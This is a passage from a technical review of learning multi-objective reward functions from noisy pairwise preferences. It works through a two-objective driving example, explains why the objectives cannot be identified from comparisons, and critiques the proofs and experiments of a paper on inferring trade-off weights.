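# Learning multi-dimensional reward functions from noisy and suboptimal pairwise preferences

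## Reward vectors, comparisons and what a choice reveals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a simulated car, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, and agents often find ways to score well that the designer never intended. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead watches two short behaviours and picks the better one, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain many such picks.

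Most tasks have more than one objective. A car passenger, for example, wants both speed and safety, which conflict. Engineers usually combine the objectives into a single number with weights fixed in advance. Hayes and Rădulescu (2022) describe how engineers set the weights, train, check the behaviour, and rework the reward until the behaviour is acceptable. They warn that the results may be suboptimal in practice. The alternative is to keep a reward vector, with one number per objective, and treat the weights separately. The problem is then to find out how much of the vector and the weights can be recovered from choices between two behaviours, and how much can still be recovered when the person choosing makes mistakes.

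### One road, two objectives

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each moment the environment is in some state, which for a car might be the positions and speeds of the car and nearby vehicles. The agent takes an action (steer, brake, accelerate) and the environment moves to a new state, with some randomness. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

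In the multi-objective version, the reward function returns a vector of d numbers at each step, one for each objective. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) gives the example of a car that must balance safety, speed and passenger comfort. The example below uses only speed and safety, so d is 2. A trajectory's vector return is the sum of its reward vectors. This example omits the discount factor that many authors apply to later rewards. Suppose that in trajectory A the car overtakes a slow lorry, and the vector return is (4, 1), with 4 for speed and 1 for safety. In trajectory B the car stays behind the lorry, and the vector return is (1, 3).

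Neither trajectory is better on both objectives. To rank them, someone has to decide how much each objective matters. Scalarisation turns a vector return into one number, the trajectory's utility, usually by taking a weighted sum with trade-off weights w that are non-negative and add up to one. At equal weights, A has utility 2.5 and B has 2.0. For a passenger who gives speed a weight of 0.3 and safety 0.7, A has utility 1.9 and B has 2.4.

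A and B can also represent the average results of two policies. Both policies are on the Pareto front, the set of policies for which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A policy with average results of (1, 1) would not be on the front, since A matches it on safety and beats it on speed. A compromise policy D averaging (2, 2) would be on the front, because neither A nor B beats it on both objectives. But D is never the best choice under a weighted sum, because its utility is 2 whatever the weights, while the better of A and B always has a utility of at least 2.2.

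This is a limit of the weighted sum, and a passenger who dislikes extremes might well want D. But anyone whose utility is a weighted sum doesn't need D. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes more generally that computing the whole Pareto front is often unnecessary. In many cases it is enough to compute a convex coverage set, a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible choice of weights.

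### From utilities to choices

People do not always pick the option they value more. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons, and which also serves to rate sports teams from match results. It makes the chance of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference in utility:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [wᵀG(A) − wᵀG(B)]))

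Here G is the vector return, wᵀG is its weighted sum, and β is the choice precision. At β = 0 the chooser tosses a coin. As β grows, the choice approaches perfection. With the two trajectories above the model gives:

| Weights (speed, safety) | Precision β | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 62% |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 50% |
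| (0.3, 0.7) | 1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 38% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 92% |

Changing the weights can change the chooser's favourite, while raising the precision only makes her pick it more reliably. The table also shows that one answer gives little information. If a perfectly precise chooser takes A, we learn only that her weight on speed exceeds 0.4. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a thesis on robots that learn from comparisons, Bıyık (2022) calls this an important limitation of comparative feedback.

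To fit the model, an algorithm looks for the reward or the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [ y ln P(A over B) + (1 − y) ln(1 − P(A over B)) ]

The sum runs over all comparisons, and y is 1 when the chooser took the first option and 0 when she took the second. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, set y to a half when the chooser has no preference. Suppose a passenger picks A. At precision 1, that answer adds 0.47 to the loss under weights (0.5, 0.5) and 0.97 under (0.3, 0.7), so it shifts the estimated weights towards speed. The loss also depends on the assumed precision. With equal weights and β = 5, an answer of A adds 0.08 and an answer of B adds 2.58, so a single accidental answer can outweigh many correct ones.

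Even for a single objective, the model cannot recover the scale of the reward, because precision and utility enter only as a product. A chooser with doubled utilities and β = 1 behaves exactly like one with the original utilities and β = 2. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which studies learning from several experts of unequal reliability, proves that choices determine the reward only up to a common scale and shift when the experts' precisions are unknown. Many researchers set β to 1, which amounts to choosing a unit. The problem is worse when the noise differs from item to item. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone then cannot separate the size of the noise from the size of the reward.

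Choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding one point to the reward of every time step doesn't change any choice between segments of equal length. But as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out, it can change the best policy in any task that ends on success or failure. For example, if a car earns an extra point for every second on the road, circling the block can earn more reward than driving straight to its destination.

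How serious these gaps are depends on which comparisons are available. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study what unlimited data could determine about a single-number reward. In their analysis, if a chooser of known precision compares segments of any length, including a single step against an empty segment, the choices reveal the reward of every step that can occur. The comparisons between segments of unequal length determine the constant.

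Skalse and colleagues also find that a noisy chooser can be more informative than a perfect one. A perfect chooser reveals only the order of the options. If a Bradley-Terry chooser is asked the same question many times, it might choose A 62% of the time or 92% of the time, and that percentage reveals the size of the difference in reward. In practice, nobody asks a passenger the same question a thousand times, and the researchers stress that this result relies heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise.

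### Why one person's choices hide the objectives

The obstacle specific to reward vectors is more basic, and more data does not help with it. Write R for the reward vector and take any invertible matrix M, which is a recipe for rescaling or mixing the objectives that another matrix, M⁻¹, can undo. Replace R by MR and w by M⁻ᵀw, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M⁻¹. The utility is then

(M⁻ᵀw)ᵀ(MR) = wᵀM⁻¹MR = wᵀR.

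The matrices cancel, so every utility stays the same, as do every choice probability and the loss on any dataset. The pairs (R, w) and (MR, M⁻ᵀw) describe what the passenger cares about differently, but we cannot tell them apart from comparisons she makes under her one fixed set of weights.

Doubling one objective and halving its weight is the simplest case. The table below adds two others.

| Account of the objectives | Return of A | Return of B | Weights | Utilities of A and B |
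|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 1) | (1, 3) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 and 2.0 |
| Speed doubled, its weight halved | (8, 1) | (2, 3) | (0.25, 0.5) | 2.5 and 2.0 |
| Rescaled so that the weights sum to one | (6, 0.75) | (1.5, 2.25) | (1/3, 2/3) | 2.5 and 2.0 |
| First objective is the average of speed and safety | (2.5, 1) | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | 2.5 and 2.0 |

The third row shows that the trick still works when the weights must add up to one. Halving a weight breaks that rule, but rescaling both objectives restores the sum. In the fourth row, the passenger appears to give safety no weight because the first objective has absorbed it. The second objective has a weight of zero, so it could be anything, even the colour of the car. Choices under one fixed set of weights therefore reveal a scalar utility but do not determine its components.

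This ambiguity does not matter if the only purpose is to drive this passenger as she likes, because the scalar utility is enough for that. More generally, Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. It matters when somebody changes the weights. The reward vector with speed doubled fits the first passenger perfectly, but it gives the wrong prediction for a new passenger who states weights of (0.3, 0.7). A now scores 3.1 and B scores 2.7, so the model predicts a 60% chance that he picks A, compared with 38% under the original objectives.

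Adding more people helps only partly. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) models how different users judge language models' answers. All users share a set of basic reward directions, and each user has their own weights, which may be negative. The same cancellation applies to the whole population at once. Unlimited data would determine each user's overall reward and the space that the shared directions span, but not any individual direction. An analyst could choose a matrix that makes one direction look as similar as desired to "helpfulness", for example, without changing any prediction. The paper therefore reports only quantities that do not depend on the choice of matrix.

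### What a method has to add

Any method that recovers objectives or meaningful weights must use something besides one person's choices, and methods differ mainly in what else they use.

The simplest addition is to know the objectives already. If engineers can compute speed and safety for every trajectory, R is fixed and only w must be learned. The choices also determine the precision β, because they determine the product βw, whose entries sum to β since the weights sum to one. When nobody can write the objectives down, demonstrations can provide information about them, while comparisons are used to learn the weights. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces ambiguity when each settles something the other leaves open. They also caution that most sources seem to leave similar things open within a single environment.

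Mu and colleagues attach a weight vector to every question, so the chooser says which segment is better if, for example, safety has a weight of 0.7. Because the weights are given, they can't change to compensate when the matrix M changes R, and questions under enough different weights rule out every M except the identity. These questions are harder to answer, because the chooser has to imagine a trade-off that may not be her own.

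Asking for a separate label on each objective, such as which trajectory is safer and which is faster, avoids this problem. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects one set of comparisons for each human value and fits one component of the reward vector to each set. Comparisons can also be separated by chooser. In *LEMUR* (2026), each teacher's comparisons train a separate reward function, which becomes one objective. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) instead learns features that all users share and a set of weights for each user. This is convenient because users only have to rank pairs and never have to explain their criteria, but the matrix ambiguity remains.

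The last addition is to let the chooser declare two trajectories incomparable, as Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) do in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. This narrows the ambiguity a good deal for two objectives and much less for three or more. Drago and colleagues object that stated weights and per-objective labels in effect turn a multi-objective problem back into single-objective ones. That description is fair, but whether this reduction is a defect depends on whether people can answer the simpler questions reliably.

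### Four faults of choice

So far the chooser has followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Real choices differ from what the chooser wants, or from what the model assumes, in four ways that require different remedies.

Random error doesn't consistently favor one kind of option, and the passenger might answer differently if asked the same question again. In the Bradley-Terry model, such errors are common when two options have similar rewards and rare when their rewards are far apart. A label-flip model is cruder because it assumes that someone who prefers A will select B by mistake with the same small probability, however obvious the question.

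Systematic bias shifts choices in the same direction every time, so asking more questions only makes the learner more confident of the wrong answer. One example is short-sightedness, in which the end of a clip counts for more than its beginning. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, a near miss ten steps before the end has only about a third of the weight of one at the end. Knox and colleagues study a subtler case, comparing two segments with the same return of −2 in a task that deducts one point per step. One follows the best possible route, while the other ends up four points worse off than the best route would have. Someone who judges by return is indifferent between them, but Knox and colleagues suspect that people prefer the first because they judge decisions as well as outcomes. Such a preference is rational, even though it doesn't fit a model that assumes people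 choose by return.

Inconsistency means that no single utility explains one person's answers. She may prefer A to B, B to D and D to A, and keep doing so when asked again, although an isolated cycle can also come from random error. Her weights may also change. For example, a driver with β = 1 may use weights of (0.5, 0.5) on dry roads and (0.3, 0.7) in rain. Over equal numbers of dry and wet days, he picks A half the time. An algorithm that assumes a single set of weights would infer (0.4, 0.6) from that pair, a trade-off he never uses. Bıyık describes the same effect in a driving study, where a preference with two modes looks like noise to an algorithm that fits one reward function.

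Disagreement between people produces the same numbers. If two passengers each hold one of the driver's two sets of weights, their pooled answers again point to a compromise that neither of them holds, even though neither has made a mistake. Recording who gave each answer helps in this case, but it would not help with the driver whose weights depend on the weather.

Pooling also loses information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose nine passengers prefer A by 0.5 units of utility and a tenth prefers B by 10. On average B is better by 0.55, yet the pooled answers favour A 56% of the time, just as they would if all ten preferred A slightly. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that once there are two types of user, no algorithm can learn the ranking by average reward without information about who answered.

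A suboptimal demonstration differs from all four. People often perform poorly when they steer a robot by remote control, which Bıyık attributes to awkward controls, the number of joints to coordinate, and limited human attention. A person may know exactly what she wants the robot to do but be unable to make it do so. An algorithm that assumes her demonstration is optimal will infer from its jerky movements that she prefers them.

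Comparing two driving segments requires judgement rather than driving skill. A person's choice can be right or wrong whether both segments are driven badly or both are driven excellently. "Suboptimal" data can therefore mean bad driving or bad judging, and a method that works despite one may fail with the other.

### Scripted choosers and measures of accuracy

Researchers cannot observe a passenger's real reward function, so they cannot check whether a method has recovered it. Most experiments therefore use a scripted chooser, a program that computes the utility of each segment from a reward function the researcher has written and answers accordingly. According to *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, this allows exact scoring because the reward is known, and a program answers immediately where people would take weeks. Earlier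 studies had mostly scripted perfect choosers, which Lee and colleagues considered unrealistic. They added versions that choose with a set amount of randomness, flip one label in ten, give too much weight to the end of a clip, declare ties, or skip a question when both segments are poor.

A simulated user makes only the kinds of mistakes its programmer thought of. Very often it follows the same Bradley-Terry model that the learning algorithm assumes, which makes the test very easy. Eldagla and colleagues found that, with simulated users, predicting a person's choices from that person's own fitted reward was 40 percentage points more accurate than predicting them from somebody else's. In two datasets of real people, the advantage was about zero. They caution that real users may differ from one another in ways their model could not detect, but the gap is a reason to treat results from simulated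 users as upper limits on performance with real people.

This field commonly uses several measures of accuracy, which can give very different results. Weight error is the distance between true and estimated weights. An estimate of (0.35, 0.65) for a true (0.3, 0.7) is off by 0.05 on each objective. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two vectors and ignores their length, which is sensible when the data cannot determine scale. It equals 1 for a perfect match, but when weights cannot be negative, it can be high even for a poor estimate. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), on personalised image generation, fitted five weights to each of several synthetic users and reports similarities from 0.87 to 0.99. One of the users at the lower end had true weights of (0.22, 0.17, 0.19, 0.18, 0.24). Guessing five equal weights without asking that user anything would have scored 0.99.

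Rank correlation compares how the true and estimated utilities order a set of trajectories, and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For trajectories A, B and D, the order is B, D, A under the true weights (0.3, 0.7) and B, A, D under the estimate (0.35, 0.65). One of the three pairs has switched, so the rank correlation (Kendall's version) is 0.33, although the cosine similarity of the weights is above 0.99. A small error in the weights can lower the rank correlation a lot when trajectories have similar utilities.

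Accuracy at predicting new choices is also a popular measure. The matrix ambiguity does not affect this accuracy, so a high score is no evidence that the separate objectives are right.

Hypervolume measures policies instead of rewards. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) defines it as the volume of the region that a set of outcomes dominates, bounded below by a reference point. With the reference at (0, 0), A and B together cover an area of 6, and adding D raises it to 7. The reference point can change which outcome scores higher. From (0, 0), A alone covers 4 and B alone covers 3, but from (−2, 0), A covers 6 and B covers 9.

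*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this sensitivity and also reports expected utility, which averages the scalarised return over many possible weights and needs no reference point. If all weights are equally likely, A and B together have an expected utility of 2.9, and adding D does not change it. Both measures depend on how well the agent trained on the reward, so a poor score may be due to the training rather than the inferred objectives.

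## Inferring the trade-off weights when the objectives are already known

When engineers can compute every objective, the matrix ambiguity disappears and only the passenger's weights must be learned. Drago and colleagues call this the dual of their problem, in which the objectives are hidden and nobody asks about weights.

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) gives a theory and an algorithm for inferring trade-off weights when the objectives are known. The algorithm takes the reward vector and the environment's transition probabilities as inputs, and produces weights and policies computed from those weights. The abstract describes a more ambitious method, which would recover human preferences as hidden reward vectors.

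### Weights as regression coefficients

The first step is to subtract one vector return from the other. For the overtaking trajectory A and the cautious trajectory B, the difference Δ is (4, 1) − (1, 3) = (3, −2). The Bradley-Terry model then becomes ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the differences as inputs and the weights as coefficients. In this notation, the cross-entropy loss is

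loss(w) = Σ ln(1 + exp(−β × wᵀΔ))

where each Δ is the return of the chosen trajectory minus that of the rejected one. The loss is convex, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the best weights and cannot get stuck at a false minimum.

Suppose a passenger with a precision of 1 sees 100 pairs that all differ by (3, −2), and picks the cautious trajectory 62 times. The fitted weight on speed is 0.30. Chance could easily move her count by five in either direction, which would put the estimate anywhere between 0.26 and 0.34. Halving that range takes about four times as many pairs.

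### A cone of weights and a piece of the front

Each regression gives one weight vector, so Cherukuri and Lala repeat it on different subsets of the comparisons and form the cone of the resulting vectors, which is the set of all sums of their non-negative multiples. With two objectives, the cone is a wedge between the two most extreme estimates. The algorithm then draws weight vectors at random from the cone, computes the best policy for each, and discards any policy that another one dominates. The remaining policies are its estimate of the Pareto front.

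The cone's meaning is unclear. Cherukuri and Lala define it as the set of weights that a chooser might hold, but they also assume that a single weight vector governs the choices. Under that assumption, repeated regressions on one passenger's answers scatter around her own weights, so the cone's width measures uncertainty about those weights and shrinks as she answers more questions.

A narrow cone of weights cannot recover the whole front. If the estimates of the speed weight run from 0.25 to 0.35, every draw returns B, so the algorithm never finds A, although A is on the front. One of the paper's theorems states that every trajectory on the true front has a counterpart of nearly equal utility in the recovered set. That is false here, since under weights of (0.3, 0.7) A has a utility of 1.9 and B has 2.4. The proof only covers trajectories that are best for some weights in the cone.

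Once the objectives are known, an engineer can trace the Pareto front without asking anyone for preferences, by drawing weights from the full range and finding every policy that a weighted sum can reach. Pairwise comparisons help to decide which of those policies to use.

The number of draws is a further obstacle. With d objectives, covering all directions to within an angle ε takes on the order of 1/ε^(d−1) weight vectors, and each one requires solving a separate planning problem. At ε = 0.1, that is about ten vectors for two objectives. For 20 objectives, which Cherukuri and Lala suggest as a practical limit, it is about 10¹⁹.

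### How many comparisons the weights need

Cherukuri and Lala state that on the order of d × log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons bring the estimated weights within ε of the true ones, with probability 1 − δ. Their proof does not deliver this rate. It first shows that the average loss on N comparisons is close to the loss on unlimited data, for all weights at once, with a gap of about √(d × log(1/δ)/N). It then uses strong convexity, which means that the loss rises at least as fast as the squared distance from the true weights. The squared error is therefore no larger than a multiple of the gap:

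error² ≤ constant × √(d × log(1/δ)/N)

Solving for N gives d × log(1/δ)/ε⁴. Cherukuri and Lala correctly set the gap to ε² but leave N at 1/ε². At ε = 0.1, the two rates differ by a factor of 100.

The stated rate is nevertheless achievable by a different argument. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, look only at the slope of the loss at the true weights. With unlimited data that slope is zero. With N comparisons it is random, with a size of about √((d + log(1/δ))/N). Strong convexity then gives

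γ × error² ≤ slope × error

where γ is the smallest curvature of the loss. One factor of the error cancels, so the error is at most slope/γ, and N grows as 1/ε². The confidence term log(1/δ) is also added to d here, where Cherukuri and Lala multiply by it.

The argument requires that the utility be a weighted sum of known features, that the features and weights have bounded size, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The curvature γ shrinks exponentially as the most lopsided question becomes more lopsided, so the guarantee can be very loose when the chooser is precise. The differences between trajectories must also cover every direction well, but Cherukuri and Lala require only that they span the space, which can hold even if only one pair among thousands covers some direction.

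Zhu and colleagues show how much coverage matters with an example of four actions and three features. All but one of the questions compare the same pair of actions, and the remaining question is the only evidence about the first feature's weight. The chooser has a 27% chance of answering that question wrongly. A policy chosen using the fitted weights alone loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how often the first pair is compared. Zhu and colleagues instead propose pessimism, which rates each policy by its lowest value under any weights that are still plausible.

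Cherukuri and Lala also argue that any method needs at least about d/ε² comparisons. They imagine two choosers, one with weights (1, 0, …, 0) and the other with (cos ε, sin ε, 0, …, 0), who compare trajectories that each score one point on a single objective. Any accurate method must tell the two choosers apart. However, the proof treats every weight after the first as zero for both choosers, although the second chooser's second weight is sin ε.

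With ε = 0.1 and a precision of 1, the first chooser picks the first trajectory over the second 73.1% of the time. The second chooser does so 71.0% of the time, but the proof's shortcut gives 73.0%. Distinguishing choosers with rates as close as 73.1% and 73.0% would take about 1/ε⁴ comparisons, which exceeds the paper's upper bound. The proof avoids this contradiction only by loosening an ε⁴ to an ε².

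Restoring sin ε repairs the 1/ε² rate. The factor d then arises because the questions are random and only one pair in d − 1 distinguishes the two choosers well. The repaired argument still concerns only the weights, because both choosers face the same trajectories and therefore have the same Pareto front.

Firmer results exist for closely related problems. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, study items, such as chess players, each with its own unknown score. They prove that the best achievable squared error is proportional to σ²d/n, where d is the number of items, n is the number of comparisons and σ is the noise level, which they assume is known. Their error measure gives more weight to pairs that are compared often. They also find that asking for numerical scores reduces the error only by a constant factor.

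### What a less precise chooser costs

Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, derive how the number of comparisons needed depends on the desired precision. They assume that the differences between options follow a standard normal distribution and that the weight vector has length one. They note that the uniform-convergence tools Cherukuri and Lala use give too slow a rate. The table below applies their formulas, which omit constants and logarithmic factors, with a target error of 0.1.

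| Precision β | Comparisons needed, in order of magnitude | Relative to β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | d/(β²ε²) | 16 times as many |
| 0.5 | d/(β²ε²) | 4 times as many |
| 1 | d/ε² | the same |
| 5 | d/(βε²) | a fifth |
| 10 or more | d/ε | a tenth |

At low precision, every answer is close to random. Halving β halves the bias toward the better option, and detecting half the bias takes four times as many answers. At high precision, most answers are predictable, and only near-ties provide information about the weights. Near-ties become rarer as β grows, so extra precision helps less, and beyond a precision of about 1/ε it stops helping. Hsu and Mazumdar prove a lower bound with the same shape for low and moderate precision, although its explicit constants make it informative only in four or more dimensions.

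These figures depend on fixing the length of w, since choices identify only the product βw. A cone contains every positive multiple of its members, so Cherukuri and Lala's bound on the distance between true and estimated weights needs a known precision or a fixed length. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls any claim about the right precision vacuous without a fixed reward scale.

Requiring the weights to sum to one separates the two, but *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on model personalisation, adds the condition that the differences between trajectories span the space.

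The driving example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the passenger has weights (0.3, 0.7) and a precision of 5, and every pair differs by (3, −2). A speed weight of 0.2 with a precision of 2.5 would fit her choices equally well. An analyst who assumes a precision of 1 would need a speed weight of −0.1 to fit them, but the nearest permitted value is 0, so he would conclude that she doesn't care about speed.

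Asking a different kind of question resolves this. If one trajectory beats another by one point on both objectives, the utility difference is 1 whatever the weights. A chooser with a precision of 5 then picks the better trajectory 99.3% of the time, and one with a precision of 2.5 picks it 92% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a similar point about single-number rewards, where estimating a person's precision requires a calibration reward known beforehand.

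### The thermostat experiment

Cherukuri and Lala test their method on a simulated thermostat with three states (cool, normal and hot) and three actions (heat, cool and idle). The two objectives are energy efficiency and comfort. A scripted chooser with weights of (0.3, 0.7) and a precision of 5 compares pairs from 60 randomly generated policies. Three states and three actions allow only 27 deterministic policies, so many of the 60 were duplicates if they came from value iteration, which the algorithm uses elsewhere.

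The recovered weights averaged (0.232, 0.768) over 20 runs. The results below are from a separate comparison over 10 runs, with the weight error summed over both objectives. The two baselines without learning draw random weights that sum to one from a Dirichlet distribution.

| Method | Weight error | Cosine similarity | Spread of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.354 | 0.943 | 4.50 |
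| Fixed Dirichlet weights | 0.430 | 0.913 | 4.30 |
| Plain logistic regression | 0.139 | 0.991 | 0 |
| Cone method | 0.136 | 0.994 | 0.33 |

The cone method's advantage over plain logistic regression is 0.003, which is far too small to be meaningful over ten runs. It produces a range of policies, while plain regression produces only one, but random weights produce a much wider range and require no preference queries.

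Cosine similarity hardly separates the methods, since random weights score 0.94 and a guess of (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.93. The random baseline also looks too strong, because single weight vectors drawn uniformly from the whole range would average an error of 0.58 and a similarity of 0.82. Cherukuri and Lala probably averaged the random vectors before scoring them, which would bring them close to equal weights.

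They may have done the same with their own method, since the average vector (0.232, 0.768) by itself scores exactly 0.136 and 0.994. Scoring an average lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In a further test over 15 runs, the same full method has a weight error of 0.259, almost twice the 0.136, with a standard deviation of 0.117.

Averaging 20 runs should also remove most of the random error, so the remaining error of 0.068 in each objective's weight looks like a consistent bias towards the more heavily weighted objective. Assuming too low a precision caused a bias in that direction in the driving example. It may explain the bias here too, but Cherukuri and Lala do not report what precision their regression assumed.

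The 15-run test is an ablation, in which researchers remove or weaken parts of a method to see what each contributes. Three of the five variants have exactly the same error as the full method, 0.259 ± 0.117. This is expected for two of them, which change only how weights are sampled after the regression. The third is described as using fewer comparisons, which should change the estimate at least slightly. But this variant is named "low_K", and K is the number of sampled weight vectors in the algorithm, so the researchers probably reduced that number instead.

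A fourth variant, trained on fewer trajectories, had a lower error of 0.194, though the difference is within the noise. The fifth dropped the cone and had an average error of 3.2. Two sets of non-negative weights that each sum to one can differ by at most 2, so this variant cannot have normalised its weights. The comparison therefore exaggerates what the cone contributes. None of the five variants tests how accuracy improves with more comparisons, which is what the theory is about.

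Cherukuri and Lala also plot six inferred weight vectors and interpret the curve as human-like behaviour, since comfort stays above 0.9 until energy reaches about 0.35. The algorithm samples vectors whose length, not sum, is one, so an energy weight of 0.35 forces a comfort weight of 0.94. The curve is almost certainly an arc of a circle and would look the same whoever made the choices.

Two tests use three objectives, with 15 runs each. Adding air quality to the thermostat gives a weight error of 0.199 and a cosine similarity of 0.976. A navigation task on a three-dimensional grid gives 0.129 and 0.988. Cherukuri and Lala say that the thermostat result matches or exceeds the two-objective results. Its error is higher than the 0.136 in the baseline comparison and lower than the 0.259 in the ablation. They do not state the true weights for either test, so readers cannot tell how well guessing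 equal weights would have done.

The only precision reported is 5, at which mistakes are rare unless two policies are nearly tied. Because the experiments never vary the precision, they don't show how much accuracy is lost as choices become more random. They also include no label flips or biased choosers.

### Choosing the questions

So far the comparisons have come from a fixed or random collection. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) choose each comparison based on the previous answers, and need far fewer. They also assume that the objectives and environment are known. Their user compares two policies and always answers correctly when the utilities differ by more than a threshold t. Otherwise she calls them indistinguishable.

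The method first computes the best policy for each objective separately and asks the user for her favourite, which becomes the benchmark. Without asking the user anything more, it then picks further policies whose average returns point in directions the earlier ones do not cover. It uses binary search to find how each further policy's utility compares with the benchmark's. The search relies on lotteries between a policy and "doing nothing", which must score zero on every objective.

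Suppose a passenger comparing policies A and B has weights (0.3, 0.7) and a threshold of 0.06. She prefers B, which has a utility of 2.4, so B is the benchmark. She then chooses between A, which has a utility of 1.9, and a lottery that gives B with some probability and otherwise leaves the car parked.

| Chance of B in the lottery | Utility of the lottery | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | A |
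| 0.75 | 1.8 | A |
| 0.875 | 2.1 | The lottery |
| 0.8125 | 1.95 | Indistinguishable |

A is therefore worth about 0.81 times as much as B. This ratio and the rule that the weights sum to one give a speed weight of 0.31, after five answers in all.

In general the method needs on the order of d × log(d/t) questions. With a suitable setting chosen in advance, the resulting policy's utility is below the best by at most a multiple of d^(13/6) × t^(1/3). Because of the cube root, a user must be a thousand times more discerning to cut this limit by a factor of ten. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better guarantee is possible.

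This efficiency requires every answer to be correct. Binary search discards half of the remaining range after each answer, so one mistake can permanently exclude the true value. Its questions also move towards near-ties, where a Bradley-Terry chooser makes the most mistakes. With a precision of 1, the passenger would get the first lottery question wrong a third of the time, and the second almost half the time. Repeating each question and taking the majority answer would help, but identifying the better of two options that differ by t takes about 1/(β²t²) repetitions, which brings back the large number of questions that the search avoided.

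The questions ask people to compare policies, but a list of actions for every state means little to a passenger. Shao and colleagues therefore show how to replace any policy with at most d + 1 trajectories and their probabilities, chosen so that the average return is exactly the same. One of their examples compares a drive to the airport that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise with a subway ride that always takes an hour. Someone who dislikes risk might choose the subway even if driving had the better average return, and the method would wrongly treat her choice as evidence about her weights.

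A compromise for noisy choosers is to keep a probability distribution over the possible weights, update it after each answer, and use it to choose the next question. The usual rule is to ask the question that is expected to reveal most about the weights. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that this rule wastes questions, because many different weights lead to the same behaviour. If A and B are the only policies available, any speed weight below 0.4 keeps the car behind the lorry, so there is no reason to ask the passenger whether hers is 0.2 or 0.3. Their method instead asks the question that is expected to bring the plausible reward functions into closer agreement about, for example, how trajectories rank. They report improvements of up to 85% in learning rewards that carry over to new settings.

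## Learning objectives from demonstrations and their weights from comparisons

Considerate driving is harder to compute than speed, but many drivers can demonstrate it. *MORAL* (multi-objective reinforced active learning; Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) learns the objectives from demonstrations and uses comparisons only to learn their weights. It first learns one component of the reward vector from each demonstrator's behaviour. It then holds these components fixed and shows a chooser pairs of trajectories. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the weights and trains the agent further.

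### One component per demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Peschl and colleagues use the maximum-entropy version, which assumes that a demonstrator follows each trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward (leaving aside randomness in the environment). This extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to all possible trajectories. If a driver stays behind the lorry nine times as often as she overtakes it, then under this model the total reward for staying behind is higher by ln 9, about 2.2.

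Computing these probabilities directly means adding up the exponentials for every possible trajectory, which is infeasible in large environments. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning avoids the sum by training two neural networks against each other. One is a policy π that learns to imitate the demonstrator. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator and not from the policy:

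D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)]

Here s is the state, a is the action and f is the reward component to be learned. Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts f so that D is high for the demonstrator's actions and low for the policy's. The second improves the policy using the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f − ln π. Once the policy imitates the demonstrator perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than D = ½, so f = ln π. If the driver brakes nine times out of ten in some situation, f is −0.11 for braking and −2.30 for not braking, and the difference is again 2.2.

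MORAL repeats this for each demonstrator and stacks the results into a vector. Engineers can add a component for any other objective they know how to compute. Because the scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, Peschl and colleagues divide each component by the absolute value of the average return its own imitation policy earns.

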